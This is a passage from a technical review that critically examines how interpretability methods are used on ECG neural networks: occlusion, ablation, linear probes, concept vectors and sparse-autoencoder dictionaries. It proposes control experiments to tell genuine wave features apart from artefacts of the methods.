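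One of the two people had an inverted T wave in the PTB recordings, arguably that person's most distinctive feature, but the network trained to tell just these two people apart still focused on the QRS complex. Pinto and Cardoso attribute this to the QRS complex being so stable in clean recordings that the network can largely ignore everything else. But redundancy would be enough to explain it. If the QRS complex already separates the two people, the training loss gets close to zero, leaving little pressure to learn anything about the T wave. A network trained on T waves alone might well have scored 100% too. The result shows that a network can ignore a wave that would be obvious to a cardiologist, so a feature's usefulness is poor evidence that a network uses it.

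### Is the QRS complex a landmark for the network?

Occlusion gave the QRS complex much more weight than the other three methods did, on both databases. Pinto and Cardoso suggest that the network uses the complex to find the other waves, as many hand-built systems do. If so, hiding it would also make those waves harder to find. The 2020 paper concludes that the network appears to have learned to use the complex this way. A year later, they wrote more cautiously in *xECG* that the network may be learning to do so.

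For this to be possible, some value inside the network has to depend on the QRS complex and another wave at once. The network has four convolutional layers with filters of 5 samples, and between them three pooling layers that each keep the largest value in a block of 5. If the blocks don't overlap, the spacing between neighbouring values grows from 1 sample to 5, 25 and then 125. Each filter and each pooling block adds 4 times the current spacing, so the receptive field of the last convolutional layer is

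$$1 + 4\,(1 + 1 + 5 + 5 + 25 + 25 + 125) = 749 \text{ samples}$$

or about 3.7 seconds. Even the third layer covers 149 samples (745 ms), enough for a whole beat from the start of the P wave to the end of the T wave. The network therefore has room to relate one wave to another. Its sense of timing gets coarse, however, because neighbouring values in the last convolutional layer are 625 ms apart.

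A small classifier shows why a landmark would produce the pattern that Pinto and Cardoso saw. It finds the tallest sample in a heartbeat and returns the voltage 56 samples (280 ms) later, where the T wave peaks at 0.3 mV:

$$r = \underset{t}{\arg\max}\; x_t, \qquad S = x_{r+56}$$

The gradient is 1 at the top of the T wave and zero everywhere in the QRS complex, because a tiny change in the R peak's voltage doesn't change which sample is tallest. But if we blank the QRS complex, the top of the T wave becomes the tallest sample, so the classifier reads the flat line 280 ms after it and the score falls from 0.3 to 0. A gradient map would therefore suggest that the QRS complex is irrelevant, and occlusion that it is essential. Both results are correct, because the classifier depends on the position of the complex and hardly at all on its shape.

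A convolutional network can do something similar. Let $h$ be the voltage in mV at some position, and let $q$ be a detector that outputs 1 if there is a steep peak 280 ms earlier and 0 otherwise. For any positive $h$ below 1, $\max(0,\; h + q - 1)$ equals $h$ when the peak is there and 0 when it isn't.

### Two duller explanations

The QRS complex is the tallest wave, so hiding it changes the input most. If a network gives every sample the same weight and each wave is drawn as a triangle of typical size, hiding 100 ms around the R peak changes the output 3.6 times as much as hiding 100 ms around the top of the T wave, and 9 times as much as hiding the same length around the top of the P wave. Occlusion therefore makes the QRS complex look most important, even though this network does not detect landmarks and its plain gradient is the same at every sample.

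The comparison with DeepLIFT is harder to explain this way. In the equal-weights network, DeepLIFT with a flat reference gives the R peak five times the score of the T-wave peak, so it should favour the QRS complex at least as strongly as occlusion does, but Pinto and Cardoso found that occlusion favoured it more. The size of the change may still account for much of the gap between occlusion and the plain gradient, but something else probably contributes. The network may be using a landmark, or it may just respond abruptly when a large feature disappears.

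The other explanation is that an ECG with the QRS complex blanked out resembles no training example. Some people have very low P waves, so a missing P wave looks fairly ordinary. But a normal heartbeat never has a P wave and a T wave with nothing between them, so the network's output for such a signal may be close to arbitrary.

Neither problem is inevitable, since Hicks and colleagues' network for measuring T-wave height still worked well with the QRS complex blanked. It hardly needed a landmark, because it worked on median beats, where the T wave is always in roughly the same place. One could train the same kind of network to measure average T-wave height from five-second pieces cut at random. If blanking every QRS complex then ruined the measurement, but blanking something equally conspicuous between beats did not, that would be good evidence that the network had learned to use the complex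 as a landmark.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

The explanations predict different results for the identification network once we do something other than blank the wave. The table gives the expected fall in the correct person's score.

| Change to every beat | QRS shape identifies the person | QRS locates other waves | Only the size of the change matters | Only unfamiliarity matters |
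|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank the QRS complex | large | large | large | large |
| Insert another person's QRS complex in the same place | large | small | moderate | small |
| Put a plain spike where the R peak was | large | small | moderate | large |
| Put the same spike 40 ms later | large | large | moderate | large |
| Move the real QRS complex 40 ms later and leave the P and T waves alone | small | large | large | small |

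The small classifier above matches the predictions in the landmark column. A spike of 0.6 mV at the R position restores its score to 0.3. If the spike comes 40 ms late, the classifier reads the falling side of the T wave and the score is 0.15.

Moving the real QRS complex is the most informative test in the table. Shifting a triangular complex 100 ms wide by 40 ms changes the signal slightly more than blanking it does, measured by the sum of squared differences. So if only the size of the change mattered, the shift should do at least as much harm. It would lengthen a typical PR interval from 150 ms to 190 ms, which is still normal, so the heartbeat should not look very strange. But Pinto and Cardoso's second pooling layer works in blocks of 125 ms, so a 40 ms shift may have little effect on their network even if it uses landmarks. A much larger shift would make the PR interval abnormal and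 bring back the problem of unfamiliar input.

It is also worthwhile to match removals by energy. The usual control blanks the same length of signal elsewhere, but this leaves a big difference in energy. If the waves are modelled as triangles of typical size, the QRS complex has about 16 times the energy of the T wave and 90 times that of the P wave, so no quiet stretch has enough energy to match it. Shrinking the QRS complex instead of deleting it makes matching easier. Reducing its amplitude by a quarter changes the signal by about as much energy as deleting the whole T wave, and reducing it by a tenth matches deleting the P wave.

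Stretching an interval tests whether a network measures the time between two waves. The PR interval usually ends in a short flat stretch, and lengthening that stretch moves the P wave away from the QRS complex without changing the shape of either. If a network that detects slow atrioventricular conduction measures the PR interval, its score should rise as the interval passes 200 ms. The score should hardly change if we add the same amount of time to the flat stretch between the T wave and the next P wave instead.

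Shifting the whole window leaves every wave and interval intact, so only a network that relies on fixed positions, as EDITH's might, should fail. Pinto and Cardoso's network has in effect already passed this test, because it works on ECG segments cut without regard to where the heartbeats fall.

### The filler can decide the result

*xECGArch* (Goettling, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) trained two networks to detect atrial fibrillation from a single lead. The short-term network has a receptive field of 0.6 seconds, and the long-term network has a receptive field of 10 seconds. The study ranked the signal's samples with 13 saliency methods and removed them in that order, first by setting them to zero and then by drawing a straight line between the remaining neighbours. The table gives the area under the curve of the network's loss. A higher value means that removing samples in the ranked order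 raised the loss sooner.

| Ranking | Set to zero: short-term | Set to zero: long-term | Interpolated: short-term | Interpolated: long-term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.529 | 0.712 | 0.270 | 0.240 |
| Deep Taylor decomposition | 0.209 | 0.306 | 0.546 | 0.817 |
| Random order | 0.252 | 0.303 | 0.129 | 0.087 |

When the removed parts of the signal were replaced with zeros, gradient times input was the best of all the methods, and deep Taylor decomposition was no better than a random order. When they were replaced by interpolation, deep Taylor decomposition was the best by a wide margin.

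Gradient times input does best when the test replaces samples with zeros because it estimates the effect of that same change. For small voltages, setting sample $i$ to zero changes the score by about $-x_i \cdot \partial S/\partial x_i$, which is gradient times input with a minus sign.

Goettling and colleagues had also rescaled each recording to run from 0 to 1, so setting a sample to zero moved it to the recording's lowest voltage rather than to the flat line between beats. If a recording runs from −0.4 to 1.5 mV, zeroing one sample on the flat line creates a downward spike of 0.4 mV, taller than a typical T wave. This explains why even random removal did damage from the start.

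Goettling and colleagues prefer interpolation, because removing random samples and interpolating across the gaps had almost no effect until about 70% of the samples were gone. They take this as a sign that interpolation adds little noise, but it is also a sign that interpolation removes little information. At 500 samples per second, the remaining 30% still include a real sample about every 7 ms, enough to draw every wave quite well. They also point out that smoothing away the small, rapid waves of atrial fibrillation does not put P waves in their place, so the result still doesn't look like a normal ECG. In their view, the ideal test would replace fibrillatory waves with P waves in recordings with fibrillation, and do the reverse in recordings without it.

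### Removing the P wave from an atrial fibrillation network

In October 2026, Mishra and colleagues published a removal experiment that controlled for the amount of signal removed. In atrial fibrillation the atria quiver instead of contracting together, so the ECG has no P waves and the RR intervals are irregular. Software located the R peaks in 20,000 recordings and blanked one stretch of signal per beat, at a fixed distance from the peak, in all 12 leads. For the control, it blanked the same total length at random positions.

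| Blanked interval | AUROC | Share of fibrillation cases detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.975 | 87% |
| P wave | 0.707 | 20% |
| QRS complex | 0.726 | 6% |
| T wave | 0.956 | 61% |
| Random positions | 0.962 | 76% |

The size of the change can't easily explain the P-wave result. Blanking the P-wave interval lowered the AUROC slightly more than blanking the QRS complex did, although the P wave has only about a hundredth of the energy of the QRS complex in a normal beat. The T wave is a useful second control because it has more energy than the P wave and blanking it leaves gaps that follow the heartbeat just as regularly, yet doing so barely lowered the AUROC. These comparisons are much better evidence of reliance on the P-wave interval than a saliency map would be.

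It is less clear how the network uses the interval. With the interval blanked, the network missed most of the real cases of fibrillation, so it may be detecting the quivering itself, which blanking removes. Mishra and colleagues conclude that their network follows the diagnostic criteria, one of which is the missing P wave. But if it treated a missing P wave as a sign of fibrillation, blanking the interval should make it misclassify healthy people and still detect the real cases.

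The filler could also explain the result. Before the signals reach the network, software rescales each recording so that its 1st and 99th percentiles become −1 and 1, which puts zero at their midpoint. If the percentiles are −0.8 and 1.2 mV, zero corresponds to 0.2 mV, and a blanked interval becomes a small plateau just before each QRS complex, somewhat like a P wave. This would happen only if the zeros were inserted after the rescaling, and the article does not specify the order for this experiment. Repeating the experiment with a flat line at the true baseline would show whether the filler was responsible.

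Removing the QRS complex takes away both its shape and the usual marker of the rhythm, so either loss could explain the result. Mishra and colleagues favour the loss of rhythm. Replacing each complex with a plain spike at the R position would keep the timing but discard the shape, so detection should largely recover if they are right.

Removal experiments on other diagnoses have given less clear-cut results. *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory* describes a network by Cho and colleagues that detects heart attacks. Masking the QRS complex lowered the AUROC by 0.044 for heart attacks that raise the ST segment and by 0.107 for those that don't. Masking the T wave lowered it by 0.043 and 0.070. The review takes the larger loss from masking the QRS complex in the second group as a sign of the complex's diagnostic importance. The complex's size could explain why masking it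 did more harm than masking the T wave in that group, but not easily why the two losses were nearly equal in the first. Both masks did more harm in the second group, perhaps partly because the detection of subtler cases is easier to disrupt.

### Training on one wave at a time

To isolate a wave, software usually delineates the ECG and sets everything outside that wave to zero, as *Wave masking enhances electrocardiogram reconstruction with linear regression* describes. If a network is trained on these masked ECGs, the gaps are not unfamiliar to it. As with ROAR, the experiment shows what information the wave holds, but gives little evidence of what a network trained on the whole ECG would use.

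*Deep Learning Predicts Myocardial Infarction Incidence From Multiple ECG Features* (Downes, Cavarra and colleagues, 2025) compared the ST segment with the full ECG for detecting heart attacks, using recordings from 2,043 patients and 2,050 healthy people. The network trained on the full ECG was 90.0% accurate, with an AUROC of 0.88, and the one trained on only the ST segment was 85.9% accurate, with an AUROC of 0.84. So the ST segment was nearly sufficient on its own. The test set was a tenth of the data, about 409 people, so the accuracy gap is about 17 people, and chance could explain a good part of it.

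Downes and colleagues conclude that the QRS complex is important for detecting heart attacks, mainly because Grad-CAM highlighted it and because it was longer in the patients. The comparison itself cannot show this, because the full ECG also adds the P wave, the T wave and the heart rate, any of which could have improved accuracy. Training a network on the ST segment plus the QRS complex would have tested the conclusion more directly.

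In *SHAP-Based Feature Augmentation and Stacking Ensemble Learning* (July 2026), Ko, Hung and colleagues trained separate models to detect abnormal blood potassium from the P wave, the QRS complex, the T wave and every combination of them, seven in all. Comparing all seven can show whether two waves carry the same information or add to each other. However, each patient had a separate set of models, so the differences a model found between a patient's normal and abnormal beats might partly be differences between recording occasions. Ko and colleagues also describe an experiment by An and colleagues, who masked waves in a network already trained on whole ECGs. Masking the P wave had little effect, while masking the QRS complex or the T wave markedly lowered the AUROC.

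The two xECGArch networks also isolate information, by limiting how much of the signal each network can combine. The short-term network's receptive field of 0.6 seconds is too short to compare one RR interval with the next, except at very high heart rates. Its F1 score was still 94.2%, compared with 95.1% for the long-term network and 95.4% for both together, so the shape of the waves is nearly sufficient for detecting atrial fibrillation in these data. The separation is incomplete because both networks average their last layer over the whole recording. This could let the short-term network estimate how often beats occur, and people with atrial fibrillation often have a fast heart rate. *Cross-domain transfer learning strategy enhances interpretability of deep learning model explanations*, a follow-up by the same group, warns of the reverse problem: the long-term network may be using the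 shape of the QRS complex instead of the spacing between R peaks.

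## Wave measurements inside the network

Ablation can show that a network's output depends on a wave, but not what the network computes from it. A network that fails without the T wave may measure the wave's height, or it may only respond to a gentle slope in roughly the right place. To find out, researchers try to recover familiar measurements, such as wave height, from the network's activations, which are the numbers its internal layers produce for a given ECG.

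Attia, Lerman and Friedman (2021), in *Deep neural networks learn by using human-selected electrocardiogram features and novel features*, looked for wave measurements inside two convolutional networks from earlier work. One estimates a person's age from a ten-second, 12-lead ECG, and the other tells men from women. Neither was trained with wave labels. The researchers ran 100,000 other ECGs from the Mayo Clinic through both networks and kept the 640 outputs of the last convolutional layer. For each ECG, the hospital's software had also extracted 245 human-selected features from a median beat, including the height, area and duration of each wave in each lead, and intervals such as PR and QT. The researchers fitted models relating the outputs to these features on half of the ECGs and tested them on the other half.

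### Decoding one measurement at a time

To recover each measurement, Attia and colleagues fitted the simplest kind of probe, a weighted sum of the activations:

$$\hat{z} = b + \sum_{j=1}^{640} w_j\, a_j$$

Here $a_1$ to $a_{640}$ are the activations, $\hat{z}$ is the predicted measurement, and the weights $w_j$ and the constant $b$ are the values that fit the first 50,000 ECGs best. The table gives R squared on the other 50,000. For measurements that exist in every lead, it shows the lead with the best result.

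| Measurement | Age network | Sex network |
|---|---|---|
| Average RR interval | 0.835 | 0.818 |
| Maximum R-wave height | 0.824 | 0.862 |
| T-wave height | 0.774 | 0.794 |
| P-wave area | 0.725 | 0.676 |
| QRS duration | 0.670 | 0.753 |
| QT interval | 0.620 | 0.604 |
| P-wave duration | 0.573 | 0.523 |
| PR interval | 0.429 | 0.368 |
| T-wave duration | 0.248 | 0.255 |

Apart from heart rate, timing measurements are harder to decode than wave sizes. This matters for the claim about landmarks, because if a network had located the starts of the P wave and the QRS complex, a probe could get the PR interval by subtracting one from the other. But the probes recover less than half of the interval's variation.

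Errors in the software's measurements could explain part of this. If the true duration of the T wave varies between people with a standard deviation of 25 ms, and the software's errors have the same spread, no probe can reach an R squared above 0.5. This explanation is plausible for the T wave, whose start and end are hard to locate, but less convincing for the PR interval, which delineation software measures fairly well. The layer might also encode the PR interval in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover.

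### Predicting the output from human measurements

A student model works in the other direction. It takes the human measurements as its input and learns to predict the network's output, rather than the person's actual age or sex. A linear student reached an R squared of 0.571 for the age network and 0.494 for the sex network. A small neural network with two hidden layers reached 0.702 and 0.685. (The paper's discussion section swaps these last two figures.)

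Attia and colleagues conclude that the networks mainly use features that humans recognise, but also add new features and non-linear combinations. They take the non-linear student's improvement over the linear one as evidence of these combinations. For the network that predicts sex, some of that improvement would appear even without such combinations, because the output is a probability between 0 and 1, and a straight line can't fit the way it flattens near those limits.

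A larger problem is that a student model measures how predictable the network's output is, and the output can be predictable from measurements that the network never makes. Suppose the sex network relies on a single quantity that has no name in cardiology and has a correlation of 0.8 with R-wave height. A student given only R-wave height then reaches an R squared of 0.64, the square of 0.8. A student given 245 measurements has many chances to find such stand-ins.

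The unexplained 30% is just as hard to interpret. Attia and colleagues list three possible causes: features that experts sense but cannot put into words, imprecise human definitions, and false associations that the network picked up from its training data. The student also lacked ordinary information about beat-to-beat variation in timing, which changes with age, because its measurements came from a median beat and an average heart rate.

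They also compared the two sets of features as a whole, using canonical correlation analysis. This method looks for a weighted sum of the network's features and a weighted sum of the human features that correlate as strongly as possible:

$$\max_{u,\,v}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xu,\ Zv)$$

For each ECG, $X$ has a row of 640 activations and $Z$ has a row of 245 measurements. The method finds a weighted sum of the activations and a weighted sum of the measurements that correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The age network had 13 pairs with a correlation of at least 0.85, and the sex network had 15. Chance can't explain this, because with 50,000 ECGs, random features would give a top correlation of only about 0.18.

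Attia and colleagues suggest that 13 pairs out of a possible 245 represent a large shared part, because the human measurements overlap so much that 14 combinations of them account for 90% of their variation. However, canonical correlation picks the combinations that match best, which need not be the 14 that vary most. It also ignores how much of the variation in the network's activations a combination accounts for, so one that accounts for a thousandth of it counts as much as one that accounts for most of it.

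### Heart rate in a network that estimates age

The age network's best result was for the RR interval, with an R squared of 0.835. Yet heart rate explains less than 0.1% of the variation in age among these patients, so the network encodes a quantity that is almost useless by itself for predicting age, the task it was trained on.

Attia and colleagues read this as a sign that some features are natural to ECGs, so that networks develop them whatever the task. They point out that the same measurements were easy to decode from both networks, even though the two were trained separately. They also write that the two networks "seem to utilize" the same human features, which moves from claiming that the networks encode the features to claiming that they use them. Those are two of the meanings of "learned" that need separate evidence, and the inference from one to the other looks least safe for heart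 rate.

Another possible explanation is that the heart rate was already in the signal, convolution passed it along, and training did not remove it. In that case, the network did not develop a feature for heart rate. This would also explain why both networks gave similar results, since both received the same kind of signal.

A third possibility is that the age network does use heart rate. If the QT interval at a given heart rate changes with age, the network needs the heart rate to correct the interval, as cardiologists do. Heart rate would then be a suppressor variable, useful in combination with the QT interval even though it doesn't predict age by itself. Heart rate's weak correlation with age therefore doesn't prove that the network ignores it.

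Other networks also hold information that their training labels did not require. In *Prognostic Significance and Associations of Neural Network–Derived Electrocardiographic Features*, Sau, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) took 5,120 activations from a network trained to detect six disorders of rhythm and conduction, and used them to sort 1.56 million people into three groups. After accounting for age, sex, known heart disease and the six diagnoses, they found that one group had a 20% higher risk of death than another. This information could be a by-product of what the network learned about the heart, or it could already have been present in the ECG signal.

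### What an untrained network already holds

An untrained layer could encode heart rate. For example, the two-weight filter from the discussion of randomised networks adds up every rise in the signal. If the voltage rises by a total of 2 mV in each beat, ten seconds at 60 beats per minute give 20 mV, and ten seconds at 90 give 30 mV. Among people with waves of similar height, this total measures heart rate almost perfectly. The filter's largest single output depends on how steep the QRS complex is, so it roughly indicates the height of the R wave. But the total is the same whether the PR interval is 120 ms or 200 ms.

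Heart rate and R-wave height ranked near the top of Attia and colleagues' results, and the PR interval near the bottom. We would expect roughly this order if much of the information had simply passed through the network. But a trained network could also produce it, so the order alone doesn't show which reading is correct.

The missing control is fitting the same probes to an untrained copy of the network. If the probe for the PR interval had an R squared of 0.43 in the trained network, a score of 0.40 in the untrained one would mean that training added little, while 0.05 would mean that training made the interval much easier for the probe to recover. Fitting the probes to the raw signal would also help, but that is a weak baseline for ten-second recordings because the R peak can be anywhere in them, which leaves a weighted sum of voltages no fixed place to find it. A median beat, where the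 waves line up, would be a much stronger baseline for wave heights.

Attia and colleagues checked whether the probes were only picking up the label by measuring how well each human feature predicts age and sex. The best feature was maximum R-wave height, with an R squared of 0.13 for age and an AUROC of 0.68 for sex. The label therefore can't account for a probe's R squared above 0.8, but this check doesn't show whether training contributed to that result.

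Berger, Prakah-Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, came close to running the missing control. They fitted linear probes to an untrained convolutional network and to five pretrained ECG networks, but the probes predicted diagnoses and other clinical outcomes rather than measured intervals. The table shows the average AUROC over all labels in each test.

| Test | Untrained network | Best pretrained network |
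|---|---|---|
| Five broad diagnostic groups | 0.861 | 0.909 |
| Labels for wave shape | 0.756 | 0.853 |
| Labels for rhythm | 0.787 | 0.968 |
| Structural heart disease, confirmed by ultrasound | 0.773 | 0.791 |

On the broad diagnostic groups, the untrained network scored higher than two of the five pretrained ones, which scored 0.821 and 0.824. For complete left bundle branch block, it reached 0.973. Berger and colleagues suggest that the clinical signal is so obvious that random convolutions don't distort it. They also tested 36 other untrained networks that varied in design and signal preparation. On the broad groups, the convolutional networks averaged 0.87 and the transformers, which don't use sliding filters, averaged 0.76. Some of the probe performance that researchers might attribute to training therefore seems to come from convolution itself.

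Training still helps, most clearly for rhythm, and it helps more when labels are scarce. With only 1% of the labelled examples, a probe on the untrained network classified rhythm no better than chance (0.499), while a probe on the best pretrained network reached 0.834. An untrained network may contain the information, but in a form that takes many examples to extract. It would therefore be useful to report how many examples a probe needs for the PR interval, as well as its final performance.

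### When the probe does the work

A probe can also score well by learning the task itself. Researchers who study language models test for this with control tasks, in which the probe predicts randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well on the random labels as on the real ones, it is good at memorising, and its score is weak evidence about what the network has learned.

Memorising is not a serious worry for Attia and colleagues' probes. A weighted sum with 640 weights, fitted to random numbers for 50,000 ECGs, would reach an R squared of about 0.013 on those ECGs and roughly zero on new ones. Memorising would be a worry for a large probe fitted to a few hundred recordings, especially if the same people appear in both the fitting and the test data.

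A probe might also calculate the measurement itself. A delineation network used as a probe, for instance, would succeed on any layer that still held the signal. Probes therefore need to be simple, and the untrained network is the better control here because it gives the same probe the same opportunity to calculate the measurement.

For ECGs, a more useful control task might be to decode a measurement that is real but clinically meaningless, such as the voltage 130 ms after the R peak minus the voltage 210 ms after it. The PR interval should be easier to decode than arbitrary measurements of similar difficulty if the network is organised around clinical landmarks, but not if it merely preserves the signal.

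### Erasing a measurement

Researchers can test whether a network uses a measurement by erasing or changing it inside the network and watching the output. Removing only the part of the activations that a probe uses can leave much of the measurement behind. Suppose one activation is $a_1 = h + d$ and another is $a_2 = d$, where $h$ is the height of the T wave and $d$ is unrelated baseline drift. The best probe for $h$ subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. If we remove the part of the activations that lies along these weights, both activations become $h/2 + d$. The probe's output is now zero, but a new probe or the next layer can still pick up the height.

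A better choice is to remove the direction in which the activations vary together with the measurement. Let $c$ be the list of covariances between each activation and the measurement, and let $\bar{a}$ be the average activations. The edited activations are

$$a' = a - c\,\frac{c \cdot (a - \bar{a})}{c \cdot c}$$

The covariance between $a'$ and the measurement is $c - c\,(c \cdot c)/(c \cdot c) = 0$, so no weighted sum of the entries of $a'$ can predict the measurement better than guessing its average. In the example, this replaces $a_1$ with a constant and leaves $a_2$ unchanged. It also removes one of the two copies of the drift, which is a typical side effect.

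To test whether the age network uses heart rate, one would erase it from the 640 activations, pass the result to the remaining layers and compare the new age estimates with the old. If the estimates hardly change, the network encodes heart rate but does not use it, at least not in a form that a weighted sum can recover. If they change a lot, two more checks are necessary. Erasing a random direction with the same amount of variation should change the estimates less. Heart rate and the QT interval are also correlated, so erasing one partly erases the other, and the change must be larger than the loss of QT information would explain. Attia and colleagues did not intervene in this way, so their study gives good evidence that both networks encode many wave measurements but no direct evidence that they use them.

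### How far standard measurements go in identifying people

The same uncertainty applies to networks that recognise people. In Scagnetto's comparison, described earlier, a network that received 13 fiducial features picked the right person out of about 20,000 much less often than one that received the raw signal. The gap is wider when the task is to confirm a claimed identity. With the threshold set to let through one impostor in 1,000, the feature network accepted 28.0% of genuine claims and the raw-signal network accepted 90.8%. At one impostor in 10,000, the figures were 11.2% and 82.0%.

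The raw-signal network's accuracy at different sampling rates suggests what the 13 features leave out. The network identified 81.2% of people at 1,000 samples per second, 77.6% at 500 and only 65.1% at 250. Even at 250, a sample arrives every 4 ms, which is enough to draw each wave and measure the usual intervals. The lost information must be in finer detail than that, unless the network did worse for another reason. For example, if its filters kept the same number of samples, each one covered four times as much of the heartbeat at 250 samples per second as at 1,000.

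The network also did better when Scagnetto rescaled all recordings by the same amount than when it rescaled each one separately. Scagnetto suggests that a common scale keeps the training and test data statistically aligned. But separate rescaling also removes the absolute voltage, so the improvement may come from the heights of the waves, which the 13 features don't include.

A fairer comparison would give the feature network something like Attia and colleagues' 245 measurements. If that network then came close to 81%, ordinary measurements would contain most of the information needed for identification. Showing that the raw-signal network relies on those measurements would require probes and erasure.

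### Concept vectors across five copies of a network

A concept vector is a probe that researchers use as a direction. They collect examples with and without some property, fit a linear boundary between the two sets of activations, and take the direction that points across it. They then check whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's score. The usual summary is the share of test examples for which it would:

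$$T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,v \cdot \nabla_a S(a_i) > 0\,\big]$$

Here $v$ is the concept vector, $\nabla_a S$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the activations, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds. This measure includes the effect on the output, so it comes closer than a plain probe to testing whether the network uses the concept.

Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, applied the method to a network that detects atrial fibrillation in ten-second stretches of day-long recordings. The network had an AUROC of 0.976 on new patients. They tested three concepts, which were irregular timing between beats, the share of abnormal beats, and the distance in time to a change of rhythm. These describe rhythm rather than individual waves, but the method would be the same for a P wave. They tested each concept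 at three depths, giving nine results, and compared the concept vectors with vectors fitted to randomly labelled examples.

Eight of the nine results were statistically significant. But irregular timing is a defining feature of atrial fibrillation, so the vector for irregular timing might only have separated fibrillation from other rhythms. The researchers therefore rebuilt all the vectors from stretches without fibrillation. Six results stayed the same, one changed direction, one lost significance and one gained it.

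Jennah and colleagues then trained four more copies of the network from different seeds. Four of the nine results were significant in opposite directions in different copies. In the middle of the network, for example, a step towards irregular timing lowered the fibrillation score in two copies and raised it in two others. They count three results as replicated and two as inconclusive. One of the three, the distance to a rhythm change in the middle layer, was not significant in the reference network, so by their own rule only two replicated. Those two are in the early layer, where irregular timing and abnormal beats raised the score in all five copies.

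The formula may contribute to the instability because it counts only the direction of an effect, so a concept that raises every score by a negligible amount gets a perfect 1. If the true effect is near zero, a small difference between copies can flip the sign for most examples. Reporting the size of the effect would show whether the copies disagree or whether none of them depends much on the concept. Either way, a concept vector from one trained network is poor evidence about what training on diagnoses generally produces.

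### Units and clusters that line up with waves

Concept relevance propagation examines a network's own units without fitting a probe. It starts like layer-wise relevance propagation, but at a chosen layer it lets through only the share of the score that belongs to one unit, producing a separate saliency map for that unit. Wolff, Ammar and Demler (2026), in *Distilling knowledge from AI models used to detect heart conditions*, used it on a network that detects atrial fibrillation with an AUROC of 0.96.

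Units in the lower layers lined up with particular parts of the wave, but those in intermediate layers often combined several medical concepts. When the researchers kept only the 25 most relevant units in the last layer, less than 0.5% of the total, the AUROC did not fall. Those 25 units are therefore sufficient, but they may not be necessary, because another 25 might have done just as well and the study's abstract gives no figure for performance without them.

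Boubekki, Patlatzoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining deep learning for ECG using time-localized clusters*, come closer to claiming that a network learns ECG waves without being taught them. They trained a network on five broad diagnostic groups and sorted its activations at every moment of the recording into 20 clusters. The clusters lined up with the P wave, QRS complex and T wave, structure that they say the network "has not been explicitly taught". In normal ECGs, three clusters corresponded to the start, peak and end of the T wave.

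They also fitted a standard classifier that received only the proportion of time each ECG spent in each cluster. It was 87% accurate on the true labels, compared with 86% for the network and 77% for the same kind of classifier given the raw signal. The clusters therefore keep much of the information that matters for diagnosis.

It is less clear whether training created the clusters. Any layer whose values depend on a short stretch of signal will produce similar activations for similar stretches, and all T-wave peaks look more like each other than like a QRS complex. Sorting short pieces of raw voltage, or the activations of an untrained network, into 20 clusters should therefore also separate the waves to some extent. The useful measure is how much better the trained network's clusters match the landmarks than these two baselines do.

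### Dictionaries for foundation models

Since units often mix several concepts, some researchers now use a sparse autoencoder to pull them apart. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few of them:

$$a \approx b + \sum_{j} z_j\, d_j$$

The $d_j$ are the dictionary entries, and $z_j$ is the activity of entry $j$. At any one time, most $z_j$ are zero. Two papers from July 2026 applied this method to ECG foundation models.

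These foundation models learned "without supervision" in a different sense from EDITH or the age network. Most had no diagnostic labels. They were usually trained to fill in hidden parts of the signal, which directly rewards encoding the shapes of waves, since redrawing a missing T wave requires information about the height of the others. Some were trained with other sources, such as written reports or heart scans. Finding wave measurements in a foundation model is therefore weak evidence that a network trained only on names or diagnoses would contain them too.

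In *CADENCE*, Duan, Naik and colleagues (2026) analyzed a six-layer transformer that cuts each lead into 100 ms patches, about the length of a P wave, so a ten-second, 12-lead ECG has 1,200 patches. They trained a dictionary of 8,192 entries for each layer, with an average of 128 active per patch. For each diagnosis, they chose the entry whose highest activity anywhere in an ECG best separated people with the diagnosis from people without it, as measured by AUROC.

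In the last layer, the best dictionary entries had an average AUROC of 0.88 for diagnoses, compared with 0.78 for the best of the transformer's own 768 units. For abnormal intervals, the averages were 0.90 and 0.83. The best entries were chosen and scored on the same ECGs, and 8,192 entries offer more choice than 768 units. For a diagnosis with 100 cases, the best of either number of random entries would score only about 0.6, so chance alone does not explain the results. But a large set of arbitrary directions through the same activations might also contain better matches than the original units, so the comparison needs a random dictionary.

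How the scores change with depth is more informative for the question about waves.

| Label | Best entry, layer 1 | Best entry, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Left bundle branch block | 0.895 | 0.979 |
| Right bundle branch block | 0.825 | 0.969 |
| Slow sinus rhythm | 0.723 | 0.984 |
| Long PR interval | 0.703 | 0.944 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.677 | 0.954 |

Bundle branch block changes the shape of the QRS complex, which one or two patches can show. A long PR interval depends on the timing between two waves, and a slow rhythm on the timing between beats. The scores for these two conditions start much lower and rise more through the layers, which is expected if the later layers combine patches to work out timing. If the network only passed the signal along, there would be no obvious reason for single entries to become so much better at indicating a long PR interval. Repeating the procedure on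 an untrained transformer would show how much of the rise comes from training.

Duan and colleagues match entries to waves by marking on the ECG the patches where each entry is active. One entry is active between the P wave and the QRS complex in people with a long PR interval, and another just after each QRS complex. These pictures are suggestive, but information from any patch in a transformer can reach every other patch, so an entry may be active in a different place from the evidence. For instance, the entry for slow rhythm is active on the flat line between beats, although the heart rate can't be determined from a single flat patch.

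The random dictionary comes from *ECG-InterpBench* (Duan and Qiu, 2026), which covers six foundation models and 49 measurements and other properties of the waveform. For each measurement, Duan and Qiu pick the dictionary entry that does best on training data and test it on new patients. The table gives the average size of the correlation for three of the models.

| Readout | CSFM | ECG-FM | ECG-JEPA |
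|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of all the model's units | 0.651 | 0.766 | 0.726 |
| Best single unit | 0.301 | 0.385 | 0.421 |
| Best dictionary entry | 0.266 | 0.321 | 0.342 |
| Best entry of a random dictionary | 0.190 | 0.243 | 0.290 |

CSFM is the transformer from *CADENCE*. In all six models, learned entries outperformed random ones, by 0.034 to 0.088. But they did worse than the best original unit in every model, which seems to contradict the other paper.

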